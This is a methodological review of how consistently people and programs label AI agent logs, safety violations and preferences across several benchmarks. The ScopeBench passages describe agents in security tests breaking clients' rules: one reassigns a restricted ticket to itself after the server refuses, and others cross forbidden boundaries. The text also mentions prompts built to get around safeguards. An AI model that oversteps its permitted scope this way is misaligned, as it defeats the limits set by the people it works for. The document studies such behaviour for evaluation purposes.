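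Three of the questions have 28 matching labels out of 32, but kappa is above 0.75 for two of them and only 0.30 for the question about unchecked repairs. Kappa is lower for that question because almost every agent left something unchecked, and rare labels can lower kappa even when most labels match. The published labels report something unchecked in 152 of the 154 failed runs and in 36 of the 41 successful runs with screen access, so the label barely distinguishes success from failure.

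### "Not observed" or "unknown"

Reviewers marked each possible fault in the agent's work as supported by the log, not observed, or unknown. Wang and colleagues report that many disagreements were between "not observed" and "unknown".

For misinterpretation, the reviewers agreed on 1 run in 32, with a kappa of 0.028, which implies that the agreement expected by chance was only about 0.3%. Two reviewers who chose each of three options at the same rates as each other would agree by chance at least a third of the time. With three options and 32 runs, the published figures are possible only if one reviewer gave the same answer to 31 runs and the other gave a single, different answer to 29.

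Those two answers were probably "not observed" and "unknown". If so, the reviewers hardly disagreed about whether agents had misinterpreted anything. Counting both answers as "no evidence of misinterpretation" would raise the number of runs they agreed on from 1 to 30, and kappa from 0.03 to about 0.48. Between them, the reviewers would have found misinterpretation in three runs and agreed on one of those. Three runs are too few to show whether people can recognise a misinterpretation.

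Both "not observed" and "unknown" can be true of the same run. If an agent looks at a screenshot and then edits the wrong file without explaining why, a reviewer has not observed a misinterpretation but also doesn't know whether there was one. The manual doesn't settle which answer to give, but a rule could. For example, reviewers could answer "unknown" only if the log lacks the part where the evidence would appear, and "not observed" if that part is present and shows nothing. Anyone could then check the choice between the two by seeing whether the log contains that part.

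Removing "unknown" would also raise agreement, but it would force reviewers to guess when the log is incomplete. Some logs are incomplete, with 80 of the study's 2,040 runs lacking a recognised end marker. Frequent use of "unknown", however, leaves little to analyse. In 13 of the 31 game runs with screen access and substantial edits, the published label for whether the agent checked the screen after its last edit is "unknown".

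The answer options explain less of the disagreement about coding errors. In the published labels, 112 of the 154 failed runs have a coding error, 35 are unknown, and only 7 are "not observed". Because "not observed" is so rare, many of the 17 differences were probably between a reviewer who saw an error and one who did not find enough evidence for it.

A task about gears shows why such evidence can be hard to interpret. OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol had to read a drawing of connected gears and make them turn correctly in an app, but it connected two assemblies to the wrong rim. It could have misread the drawing, or read it correctly and then made a mistake in the code. Either error could produce the same finished code. Wang and colleagues let reviewers assign several faults to one run, so reviewers don't have to choose just one, but they must still decide which faults the evidence supports.

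The researchers then adjudicated all 110 differences and changed the first reviewer's label in 17 cases. The first reviewer may usually have been right, or the adjudication may have favoured existing labels. Wang and colleagues treat the labels for what went wrong as exploratory and publish the number of unknowns beside them.

### Nine yes/no questions about a robot

Annotators can agree much more often on other questions that sound interpretive. In *VABench*, Zhang and colleagues had 12 models control simulated robot arms in tasks such as putting a cube in a bowl. The models chose their own camera angles and specified each movement in millimetres or degrees. Three annotators independently reviewed each of 3,360 runs against nine yes/no criteria. They were unanimous on 95.7% of 29,232 items, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.942.

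| Criterion | Share "yes" | Unanimous | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right object | 97.4% | 97.4% | 0.72 |
| Looked for missing visual evidence and used it | 37.6% | 92.8% | 0.90 |
| Judged the position of the arm relative to the object correctly | 78.9% | 94.7% | 0.89 |
| Used the robot's commands sensibly | 98.8% | 99.9% | 0.97 |
| Followed a coherent plan | 56.5% | 97.1% | 0.96 |
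| Analysed fine details before contact | 32.1% | 87.4% | 0.80 |
| Noticed an error | 44.7% | 96.4% | 0.95 |
| Corrected a deviation before it became a failure | 12.4% | 99.4% | 0.98 |
| Changed approach after a failure | 36.9% | 96.8% | 0.95 |

Unanimity among three annotators is a stricter test than agreement between two. Every disagreement was a two-to-one split, in which one of the three pairs still agrees, so the average pair agreed on about 97.1% of items. Pairwise agreement exceeded 99% on two criteria, sensible use of commands and early correction. Kappa was above 0.9 on five of the nine criteria.

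The rubric probably explains some of the agreement. It defines each criterion by visible behaviour and gives examples of evidence for and against. A model's stated reasoning is not enough for a yes unless its actions match. For instance, to show that it looked for missing evidence, a model has to choose a new view because something is unclear, get an image that makes it clearer, and act consistently with what the image shows. Annotators also have a default answer for thin evidence. They answer no if the arm never gets close enough to an object for fine analysis, whereas a reviewer in Wang and colleagues' study might have chosen "unknown".

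Fine analysis before contact was still the hardest criterion, accounting for 424 of the 1,259 splits. Annotators have to decide, mainly from the model's movements, whether it considered details such as the gripper's angle and finger placement. A slow approach with several small turns could be careful analysis or trial and error.

These splits change which model leads on this criterion. Anthropic's Opus 5 leads with 77.9% if a majority of annotators is enough for a yes, but GPT-5.6 Sol leads with 62.5% if all three have to agree. Opus 5 therefore loses more than 15 percentage points under the stricter rule.

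The overall kappa may overstate how well the annotators agreed. The last three criteria apply only to the 90% of runs in which a majority of annotators first decided that an error had occurred. Zhang and colleagues don't report agreement on that decision, so disagreement about whether an error occurred doesn't lower the kappa. Eight of the 12 models also completed at most 15% of their tasks, and their errors may have been obvious and therefore easy to label.

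Two smaller sets of runs, one on altered tasks and one on longer tasks, contained no split votes. At the main set's rate of disagreement, 100 runs would have produced about 30 split votes on the six criteria that always apply. The annotators may have followed a different procedure for these sets, or may not always have worked independently. The records contain only vote counts, so they can't show whether one annotator was stricter than the others.

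Scoring each criterion separately at least shows where annotators disagree. In *TerraBench* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), two annotators gave a single accept-or-reject verdict on each of 50 agent logs from a benchmark of earth-science tasks. They agreed on 88%, with a kappa of 0.69. Their rubric combined eight requirements, from the format of the answer, which a program can check, to the honesty of the log. If annotators differed independently on each requirement and any difference changed the verdict, about 98.4% agreement on each requirement would produce 88% overall. But all six disagreements could equally have come from one vague requirement, and a single verdict per log doesn't show which of these happened.

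### Labels inferred from the outcome

The annotators in *VABench* could see how each run ended. An annotator who knows that the robot dropped the cube may judge its approach careless, even if they would have judged the same approach careful had the robot succeeded. If all three annotators let the outcome influence them in this way, their labels will match more often without being more accurate.

Zhang and colleagues reply with figures from the 1,680 runs for which the annotation file also recorded success or failure. Labels for fine analysis matched the outcome in 82% of runs. In the other 301, annotators marked fine analysis as absent in 116 successes and present in 185 failures. Labels for finding the right object matched the outcome in only 31% of runs, because in more than 1,100 runs the model found the object and still failed. Annotators who copied the outcome could not have produced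 these mismatches.

The reply rules out copying, but knowing the outcome could still have influenced the annotators. The published counts imply that between about 475 and 516 of these runs succeeded, so annotators credited the model with fine analysis in about three quarters of the successes and only 16% of the failures. Some gap is expected because careful analysis should help a robot succeed, but hindsight would also widen it. No successful run was marked "no" for finding the right object, which would be expected with or without hindsight. A robot can hardly pick up a cube it hasn't found, and an annotator who sees the cube in the bowl has no need to check the earlier steps.

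A simple experiment could separate the two explanations for fine analysis, which by definition happens before contact. A second group of annotators could label the same runs with the log cut off at contact. If they found fine analysis in the successful runs about as often as the first group did, hindsight would have had little effect on the original labels. Comparing agreement within each group would also show how much seeing the ending had helped the first group agree.

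Hiding the ending from graders would not work for every question. They need to see what happened later to judge whether an agent corrected its own mistake, and they can't explain a failure without knowing that there was one.

### Where a failure began

When a run fails, developers want to know which step to fix. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains failed runs shared by several agents or tools, such as a planner, an agent that finds hotels and one that checks the result. The 22 annotators, all graduate students in computer science, named the role responsible for each failure and the step where it began. The benchmark defines that step as the earliest one to introduce a decisive error that was relevant to the failure and never repaired.

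The annotators labelled 100 runs in a practice round before the main round. In the main round, 294 runs had more than one annotator, which gives 310 pairs of labels.

| | Practice round | Main round |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 296 | 310 |
| Same role | 53.7% | 66.1% |
| Same step | 24.7% | 40.3% |
| Within five steps of each other | 37.8% | 50.3% |
| More than 20 steps apart | 46.6% | 38.1% |

Annotators would rarely agree on the exact step by chance, because the runs average 156 steps, but chance agreement matters more for roles. If the annotators blamed each role about as often as it is blamed in the final labels, and the pairs came from the benchmark's five sources in the usual proportions, chance agreement on roles would be about 30% and kappa about 0.5.

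Pairs that disagreed about the step usually chose steps far apart. Of the 185 pairs that chose different steps, only 31 were within five steps of each other. Pairs that blamed the same role chose the same step 59% of the time, while pairs that blamed different roles were typically 42 steps apart. Those pairs apparently disagreed about what had gone wrong.

One likely reason is that annotators missed evidence. An annotation typically took 30 to 40 minutes, or 12 to 15 seconds per step. Logs in the middle third of the software-repair runs contain about 322,000 to 509,000 characters, roughly the length of a novel, so nobody could have read them closely in that time. The annotators also had summaries of each run written by a language model, which may have caused them to read or overlook the same passages.

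Agreement improved between the rounds even though the definition of the first decisive error stayed the same. The practice round had changed only how annotators navigated the logs, searched for errors and recorded evidence. Better searching may therefore explain some of the improvement, though the two rounds used different runs. A blind second look like the one used in Helsinki would show how many of the remaining disagreements came from overlooked evidence.

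Inconsistent labels can be good enough to rank automated methods whose scores are far apart. Zhang, Feng and colleagues rescored six methods 10,000 times on the 294 runs, each time choosing one annotator's label at random for every run. The same method found the exact step in the most runs every time.

### Whether a failure has one cause

One of the benchmark's examples shows how several answers can be reasonable. A user asked for a three-day trip from Plattsburgh to Fort Lauderdale for no more than $1,200. At step 72, a search returned hotel prices without stating whether they were per night or for the whole stay. The accommodation agent recorded five candidates at steps 73 to 77 and treated every price as the total for two nights. The group chose the property from step 74, listed at $317. The verifier approved the budget, and the manager later corrected a separate arithmetic error but did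 not change the hotel price. At $317 per night, the flights and hotel alone came to $1,230.

The official label attributes the failure to the accommodation agent at step 73. But step 73 records a property the group never booked, and the log doesn't show that this record led to the error in step 74. An annotator who followed the definition strictly could choose step 74. Someone trying to improve the system might blame the search tool for leaving out the unit, or the verifier for not asking about it. The price may not have been why the run failed, because the original evaluator rejected the itinerary for lapses of common sense and never ran its budget test.

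A correct price, a clear search result or a more careful verifier could each have kept the trip within budget. The log can show that all three were missing, but not which one to blame. The benchmark's convention is to hold whoever introduced the error responsible, rather than a verifier who missed it. If an agent faithfully carries out a mistaken instruction, the blame goes to the step that gave the instruction.

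Other benchmarks use different conventions. As Zhang, Feng and colleagues describe them, TraceElephant marks the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable, and Failure as a Process marks three points, including the first visible sign of error. MP-Bench accepts several plausible steps for the same failure. In the trip to Fort Lauderdale, any of the agents could have corrected the hotel price until the final itinerary at step 220, so failure became inevitable almost 150 steps after the official answer. Two annotators following different conventions could therefore label different steps even if they agreed on everything that happened.

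A shared convention gives most failures a single answer in principle, but annotators still have to judge whether an error was decisive. That depends on what would have happened without the error, which is not in the log. Developers could correct the suspect step and rerun the task from there. They would need several runs, since agents don't act the same way every time, but the results would replace some of the annotators' guesses with evidence.

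Few of the disagreements seem to have been impossible to settle under the benchmark's rules. Two experts reviewed the disputed labels, and a final check removed 60 of 1,200 runs for unresolved ambiguity, invalid labels or weak evidence. So at most 5% of runs were discarded as ambiguous, although about 60% of pairs in the main round had chosen different steps. This doesn't prove that the other disputes had a single right answer, because the experts settled each only once. For example, the label for the Fort Lauderdale trip passed the final check, but a second pair of experts might well have chosen step 74.

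## Judging whether an output or action breaks a safety policy

To apply a safety policy, a grader has to establish what a model wrote or did and decide whether the policy allows it. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) made both parts unusually explicit. It gave AI agents 30 security tests in which an agent can reach its goal only by breaking the client's rules.

In one test, the agent reviews a company's helpdesk portal as an ordinary user, "analyst", to check whether this account can read a code in a restricted ticket. The client tells it to "avoid changing ticket ownership, queue assignment, ticket status, or customer data". A rubric that the agent never sees lists the actions this request permits and forbids. The agent may ask the server for the restricted ticket as "analyst", because the client ordered that test. It must not use an internal function that reassigns tickets,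 log in as another user or change any data.

A grader then looks for forbidden actions in the log. In one run without the client's restrictions, an agent asked for the ticket at step 8, and the server refused. The agent reassigned the ticket to itself at step 22 and read the code at step 24. Under the restrictions, step 8 would be acceptable and step 22 a violation. The benchmark's automated judge must cite the step and the clause it breaks so that a person can check the verdict. Its instructions also settle two likely disputes by counting a forbidden request even if the server rejects it, but not one the agent only considers.

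Graders would have to use much more judgment if they were only asked whether the agent did anything harmful. Reassigning one ticket does little damage, and some graders might excuse it in a security test. With the list, they only have to find the request in the log. But someone has to write a list for every task, and graders still have to judge harm when an agent does something the list doesn't cover.

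### Giving one's own view or applying a rule

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) measured how much a written rule matters, using Twitter posts rather than AI outputs. The researchers randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20, and every annotator labelled the same 200 posts as hateful or not.

| Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
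|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Asking people to apply a short definition made no difference. The second group disagreed about much the same posts as the first, which suggests that its members relied on their own views. The detailed guidelines had a large effect. The kappas imply that when one annotator chose the rarer label, another did too about 36% of the time in the first group and 82% in the third.

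Much of the disagreement in the first group therefore concerned what people considered hateful. The guidelines kept those opinions out of the labels but did not bring the annotators to near-perfect agreement. Röttger and colleagues expect some personal judgement to persist under any guidelines, because guidelines have gaps and annotators have biases they may not notice. Their figures don't show how much of the remaining 6% came from gaps, biases or simple mistakes.

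They recommend that developers decide in advance whether they want annotators to give their own views or apply a rule. Disagreement over views may reflect real differences in what people believe, while disagreement over how a rule applies means that someone misapplied it or that it needs more work. A written rule also lets outsiders see and challenge the belief behind the labels. A company that wants a model to follow its content policy needs annotators to apply a rule, as does a benchmark that reports how often a model breaks that policy.

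### How often people agree about harmful text

Recent studies of AI safety mostly ask people to apply a rule, but the rules vary in detail. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) asked two people whether each of 1,050 replies complied with a malicious intent. For *CourtGuard* (2026), three annotators applied a safety policy from MLCommons, an industry consortium, to 850 replies, most of which responded to prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. For *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (2026), two graduate students scored 400 outputs from 1 to 5 by how far the model complied with a request that broke a usage policy. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports agreement on users' prompts rather than replies, and the prompts came from cases that an automated safety filter had misclassified.

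| Study | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Mishra and colleagues | 92.6% | 0.66 |
| *CourtGuard* | 87.7% unanimous among three | 0.79 |
| *Relevance as a Vulnerability* | 87% | 0.79 |
| *Paved with True Intents* | – | 0.55 |

None of these reaches near-perfect agreement, but the averages cover a wide range. In *CourtGuard*, the annotators were unanimous on every reply in two of the nine sets of prompts, but on only 64% of replies in another. Agreement on safety labels depends heavily on how many items are obvious, so choosing easier items can raise a benchmark's agreement without any improvement to its rubric.

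In Mishra and colleagues' study, one annotator marked 161 replies as harmful and the other marked 103. They disagreed on 78 replies, so they must have both marked 93, with the first alone marking 68 more and the second alone marking 10. Random slips would have been split more evenly. The first annotator evidently set a lower threshold for "complies", perhaps by counting partial or vague help. If both had used the same threshold and differed on only ten replies in each direction, they would have agreed on about 98% of replies.

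The counts don't show why the thresholds differed. The annotators may have interpreted "complies" differently, in which case a rule about partial help would settle most of the disputes. Or one may have worried more about letting a harmful reply through.

Cases near a rule's boundary can be hard to judge even when graders are given only that rule. The annotators for *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, saw an item, its risk category and one relevant rule, and decided whether the item broke the rule. Individual answers matched the benchmark's labels for 88.1% of the original queries but only 72.6% of the responses, which the developers had written to lie near the boundary. A language model produced the labels, so these figures don't measure agreement between people, and some mismatches may be the model's mistakes. The developers could have raised agreement by leaving out the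 borderline responses, much as the Helsinki scheme left out difficult distinctions, but the benchmark would then no longer test whether models and safety filters can tell a reply just inside the policy from one just outside it.

### Five experts and 4,897 actions

The security tests offer better evidence about agreement on rules for agents. In *ScopeJudge*, Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026) had five professional penetration testers, who attack computer systems with the owners' permission, review 100 runs of these tests. The testers labelled every tool call (a single command or request from the agent) as inside or outside the permitted scope. For each call, they saw a general policy, the client's request and the log up to that point.

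All five testers agreed on 88.1% of the 4,897 individual calls, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64. *ScopeBench* repeats these figures where it explains how the researchers checked a judge of whole runs, so they are easy to misread as agreement on runs. A run counts as a violation if it contains even one forbidden call, and all five testers gave the same verdict on only 68 of the 100 runs.

The 88.1% looks high mainly because most calls were plainly harmless. A majority of testers judged about 380 calls to be violations, but the testers disagreed about more than 580. On average, a pair of testers agreed on 93% to 95% of calls. When one tester flagged a call, another flagged it only about two thirds of the time. One tester agreed less with the others, but excluding that person, the average kappa between pairs would still be only 0.69.

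Testers rarely all agreed that a run was clean. They were unanimous on 68 runs, finding a violation in 57 and none in 11. The majority cleared another 15 runs that one or two testers had flagged. A run contains 49 calls on average, so an unusually strict tester has many chances to find a violation that the others don't see.

The kappa of 0.64 may be weak evidence about how well graders agree when they use a rubric. *ScopeBench* says its detailed rubric is available to human graders, but *ScopeJudge* does not list it among the materials the five testers saw. If they worked without it, they had to infer what was allowed from an ordinary request, and two experts could reasonably disagree about whether "avoid changing customer data" covers creating a test account. The same testers could label the runs again with the rubric to show how much of the disagreement comes from gaps in the request.

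A fixed list for all tasks also cannot replace the client's request, because the same call can be legitimate for one client and a serious breach for another. Caldwell and colleagues also tested eight language models as judges, and seven caught almost no violations when they saw only the general policy. When the judges also saw the client's request, all eight caught between 60% and 94% of violations.

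A program can still prove many violations without judgement. The code in each test lies behind the forbidden boundary, so an agent that reports the code must have crossed it. Among 1,440 restricted runs by eight models, this check proved 227 violations. Searching the logs for the code would have caught another 46 where the agent found it but didn't report it. The automated judge flagged 285 more runs in which the agent never obtained the code, for example because a server blocked a forbidden request.

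An expert audited 50 of the judge's verdicts and upheld 36. After accounting for the false alarms, a search for the code would find roughly 60% of the violations. To find the rest, a grader has to recognise a forbidden server under another name or notice whose account the agent was using.

### Lists of unsafe actions

A list of each task's unsafe actions and consequences should make a grader's work easier. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RealGUINoise*, wrote such lists for agents that use websites and phone apps full of pop-ups, delays and misleading buttons. Several annotators cross-checked the lists and discussed their differences.

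In a pilot study, a language-model judge's safety verdicts matched the consensus of human annotators in 97.22% of runs, with a kappa of 0.84. This doesn't show how often two people agree. The figures would also fit a sample of just 36 runs, with one mismatch and only three or four unsafe runs, which would be too few to show whether the lists work.

In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that people can reach near-perfect agreement when labelling agents' logs, though the questions didn't concern safety. An experienced reviewer labelled each step of a run before seeing the first annotator's labels. Kappa was 0.987 for which part of the task a step was aimed at and 0.940 for whether the step completed that part. It was lower for whether the step made progress (0.869) and whether that part of the task was possible (0.847).

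The reasons for the lower figures also apply to safety. One annotator may find an option in a submenu while the other thinks it doesn't exist. Annotators may also disagree about whether a step is progress if it adds a feature to a program but introduces a bug, because they weigh the two effects differently. Whether an agent "avoided changing customer data" can likewise depend on a fact missing from the log, or on how much weight an annotator gives a temporary change.

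### Letting a rule produce the verdict

If people agree more easily about what happened than about whether it was acceptable, it seems sensible to ask them only for the facts and have a program apply the policy. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this would give the same verdicts as asking people directly whether the policy was broken.

They wrote four simple codes: a dress code, a policy for school meals, a code for dogs in apartment buildings and rules for online comments. Each code prohibited three features, such as high skin exposure, high sugar content, a large dog or obscene language. For each code, they collected 2,000 pictures or comments and had 20 people label each one under each of two conditions:

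- In the factual condition, people said whether each of the three features was present, without seeing the code. The researchers recorded a violation if a person answered yes to any of them.
- In the direct condition, people read the code and said whether the item violated it. They then selected the features that justified their answer.

The factual answers produced more violations than the other method under all four codes, though logically the two methods should agree. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. Verdicts on individual items differed significantly for 3.5% of the comments and 37.8% of the meals, and for 63% of the meals whose features were in dispute.

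The gap remained when Balagopalan and colleagues told people in the factual condition what the labels were for, such as deciding whether clothes would suit an office. In smaller checks, neither the order in which people judged the violation and the features nor asking about compliance instead of violation made a significant difference. The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when their answer amounts to an accusation. Saying that a medium-sized dog breaks the building's rules could harm its owner, while calling it "large" is at worst a poor description.

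Part of the gap may simply come from accumulated mistakes, because a single yes among three answers makes the derived verdict a violation. If 5% of people wrongly answer yes to each of three absent features, and their mistakes are independent, 14% of the derived verdicts will be false violations. People in the direct condition also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often, which is evidence against this explanation. But they selected features as reasons for a verdict they had already considered, so this comparison isn't independent of the verdicts.

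These results suggest that two teams building safety benchmarks could grade the same outputs under the same policy and report violation rates up to 20 percentage points apart, only because one asked graders for facts about the outputs and the other asked whether the outputs broke the policy. A model trained on the factual labels also predicted more violations than people found when asked directly.

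The experiment is weaker evidence against checklists of structurally checkable criteria. People had to decide whether a dog was "large" or a meal high in sugar, which are vague judgements even without a rule attached. Weighing the dog against a set limit would leave less room for the benefit of the doubt. The study also compares the average answers of 20 people, so it doesn't show which method makes two individuals agree more often.

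Systems for checking agents come closer to a factual test. In *AgentTriage*, Ying, Zhang and colleagues (2026) decided before each run which actions the agent was allowed to take, and a program derived the verdict from the log. Suppose the policy forbids writing to a certain file. The program reports an attempted attack if the log shows only a request to write to the file, and an executed attack if a matching record also shows that the write succeeded.

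Two annotators independently gave each of 126 runs one of seven verdicts and reached a kappa of 0.79. Because they worked from the policy and the log, their own values should hardly have mattered. Their disagreements more likely came from slips or from gaps in the instructions, though the published figures don't separate the two. A program avoids lapses of attention and always gives the same verdict for the same log and policy. Its verdicts on 120 of the runs had a macro-F1 of 0.93 when compared with those settled by a third annotator.

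A program can also check only what the log records. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes a system that pays users when an agent breaks a promise, and covers only promises with objective criteria. The system detected 63.6% of 709 violations from ordinary logs. When the researchers made agents record more details, such as exactly what a user had approved, detection rose to 79.8%. A majority vote of three language models determined the reference labels for two of the three benchmarks, so some apparent misses may be errors in the labels.

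The system's 22 false alarms had two causes. In 15, the information the program needed was in ordinary language instead of a structured record. For example, a user asked an agent to email hotel details to his wife and gave her address in the request, but the program flagged the email because the address wasn't on its list of recipients. Better record-keeping would fix this. The other seven came from ambiguous rules. One rule required an agent to read a document before sharing it, and the program flagged an agent that had shared a document unread on the user's explicit instructions. The log was complete, but someone still had to decide whether the rule was meant to apply.

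Graders can make such decisions easier to review by recording which rule they used. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators record the relevant guidelines along with the label for every item. If two graders cite the same clause but give different labels, they may disagree about a fact or about how to read the clause. If they cite different clauses, the policy may not say which takes priority. The record would also show when graders give the same label for incompatible reasons.

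### Causes inferred from the labels

Most safety datasets contain labels without the reasons for them. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) try to infer the reasons from patterns in the labels. They start with BeaverTails, an older collection of prompts and replies labeled safe or unsafe, and report that any two annotators disagreed on 10% to 20% of its items.

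This figure comes from five language models acting as annotators, and the items all concern drugs, weapons and banned substances. Extrapolating from the models, Oesterling and colleagues suggest that 3,000 to 6,000 labels might change if different people relabelled the collection. They did not measure this with people.

Their method first marks which of several hundred concepts, such as ammunition or a refusal by the model, appear in each text. It then finds a small set of rules that predicts when a given annotator answers "unsafe". Comparing two annotators' rules can show what they treat differently. As a test, the researchers had one language model label texts under two instructions, first to treat weapons as safe and then to treat drugs as safe. The method recovered the difference between the two instructions.

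They then applied it to DICES, an older set of 350 conversations in which 123 people rated the safety of a chatbot's replies. Comparing people's rules with rules fitted to experts' labels revealed three common patterns:

- Some people answered "unsafe" because the user had written something harmful, even though the chatbot replied safely. They had misunderstood what they were supposed to label.
- Some objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. The policy didn't say whether this was good enough.
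- Some objected to follow-up questions about a harmful topic. The policy had no rule about these either.

Grading the prompt instead of the reply can change many labels, because a harmful prompt often gets a safe reply. In Mishra and colleagues' sample, the existing prompt labels matched one annotator's reply labels only 61% of the time and the other's only 57%.

The method can suggest a cause but can't confirm it. Occasional slips don't form a pattern it can detect, and 350 ratings per person is a small sample for choosing among so many possible rules. The researchers also had to decide what each pattern meant. They classify the dispute over changing the subject as a gap in the policy, but acknowledge that filling such a gap often means choosing between people's values. An annotator may know that the chatbot is allowed to change the subject and still think it should have corrected the user.

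### Dissent that reflects values

Oesterling and colleagues also found differences between groups of annotators. In one conversation, a user claimed that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot replied kindly before turning to Mount Everest. Millennial annotators tended to call the reply unsafe, while older ones were more likely to accept it. In another conversation, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough. Annotators with a college degree tended to see this as unsafe medical advice, but those with less education did not.

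*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) cites a study with similar results, in which men rated the same replies as less toxic than women did, and concludes that a single label can encode one group's idea of harm without anyone having chosen it. Differences between groups can also reflect knowledge rather than values. For example, a college graduate may know more about when a cough is dangerous.

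In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) collected more detail about individual raters. They had 100 people rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts, chosen because people were likely to disagree about them, and recorded the raters' backgrounds and psychological traits. Models predicted a person's ratings significantly better when tailored to that person. Tailoring would not help predict momentary slips, so part of the disagreement must come from lasting differences between people. These could be differences in values or merely in how people use the rating scale.

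A checklist can replace much of the judgement involved in grading for safety. Graders can check whether an agent contacted a forbidden server, or whether a reply gives a quantity for each ingredient of a poison. But they can't tell from the output how much risk is acceptable for the sake of a useful answer. Whoever writes the policy has to decide that, and people who apply the policy perfectly may still disagree with the decision. It is also hard to list in advance every exception that a rule's purpose would justify, such as when a user wants to share a document unread.

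Graders could say whether each output breaks the written rule, and then whether they personally think it should be acceptable. This would help separate disagreement about how a policy applies from disagreement with the policy itself. If graders disagree only on the second question, the rule is clear and the dispute is about values. If they disagree on the first, they can look for a mistake, a missing fact or a gap in the policy. Their answers to the second question would then show whether personal views had influenced how they read the rule.

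## Choosing the better of two answers

A safety policy specifies which answers are unacceptable, but rarely which of two acceptable answers is better. Developers want models to give the better one, so they show annotators two answers to the same prompt and ask which they prefer. Annotators make these choices, known as preference data, by overall judgement rather than by a written rule.

### From choices to rewards

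*Diverging Preferences* analyses two datasets from 2024 that record annotators' preferences differently. In MultiPref, four annotators compare each pair of answers and say whether one is significantly better, slightly better or no better than the other. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators score each answer separately from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, and the preference is the difference between the scores.

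Developers use the choices to train a reward model, a program that gives any answer a number. In the most common version, the Bradley-Terry model, the rewards r_A and r_B of two answers imply a probability that a person prefers A:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Training adjusts the rewards until these probabilities fit people's choices as well as possible. The developers then train the language model to write answers that earn high rewards.

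Developers usually keep only the majority's choice, which discards any disagreement. If three of four annotators prefer A, the reward model trains on the pair as if nobody had preferred B. If developers kept all four labels, the best fit for that pair would be a 75% probability that A is preferred, or a reward gap of about 1.1. But *Diverging Preferences* found that even reward models trained on every label predicted about as strong a preference for one answer in disputed pairs as in agreed ones.

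The label also hides how an annotator reached it. One prompt in MultiPref asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer takes 356 words to go through the factors to consider, and the other takes 53 words to explain that it depends on personal preference. Suppose two annotators agree completely about the qualities of both answers. They give the long answer 5 out of 5 for thoroughness and 2 for brevity, and the short answer 3 and 5. If an annotator puts weight w on thoroughness and 1 − w on brevity, the totals are:

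long answer: 5w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 3w

short answer: 3w + 5(1 − w) = 5 − 2w

The long answer wins if w is above 0.6, so an annotator with a weight of 0.7 chooses the long answer and one with a weight of 0.5 chooses the short one. Both choices are defensible, since an anxious buyer may want to read through the factors and someone already standing in the shop may not. Annotators have to supply the weights as well as the scores to decide which answer is better, and the label doesn't record either.

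### How often people choose the same answer

The best recent figures come from *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). Sixteen experts, all with at least a master's degree, compared 5,651 pairs of research reports written by AI systems, with three experts judging each pair. Two smaller studies covered qualities that are harder to define. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), participants chose the more persuasive of two arguments, and in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), participants compared stories.

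| What people compared | Same choice | Chance-corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in MultiPref | – | 0.27 |
| Answers in HelpSteer2 | – | 0.39 |
| Research reports | 71.4% | 0.43 |
| Persuasive arguments | 56.0% | 0.12 |
| Stories | just over 50% | 0.07 |

All of these figures are far below near-perfect agreement, and so are the figures for individual subjects. Among the research reports, kappa ranged from 0.35 for the arts to 0.50 for law. If the experts chose each side equally often, those values correspond to agreement on about 67% and 75% of pairs. The pairs were also difficult, because Lv and colleagues had discarded reports with obvious faults and kept the two best for each question.

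Lv and colleagues treat 71.4% as a practical upper bound for any model trained on these labels, and attribute most of their own model's remaining errors to ambiguous pairs. Whether 71.4% is a bound depends on why the experts disagree. Suppose they always agree on 43% of pairs and choose at random on the other 57%. They then agree on 71.4% overall, and no model can match the majority label more often than that, because the majority label is random on most pairs. Suppose instead that every pair has a better report, which each expert recognises 83% of the time. The experts again agree on 71.4% of pairs, but a model that always picked the better report would match the majority of three experts on 92%.

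Three votes per pair cannot distinguish these accounts, because both produce the same share of unanimous votes. Nine votes per pair could, because many pairs would split five to four under the first account, while most would split about seven to two under the second. For persuasive arguments, a language model matched the human majority on 72.0% of pairs, although people agreed with each other on only 56.0%, so in this case at least, agreement between individuals was not an upper bound on agreement with the majority.

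People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT, so they did not have to guess what the user wanted. Only one answer in each pair used stored facts about the participant. When ten participants repeated 75 of their choices three days later, they preferred the same answer in 68.0% of cases. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called an answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better.

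If participants randomly departed from a stable preference in one choice out of five, that alone would produce the 68%, and two people with identical tastes would agree no more often. The true rate of reversal is probably lower, because participants could answer "about the same" on the second occasion, which counted as a mismatch. The sample is also small. Still, agreement of around 70% between people doesn't by itself show that their tastes differ.

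### Averages over a panel

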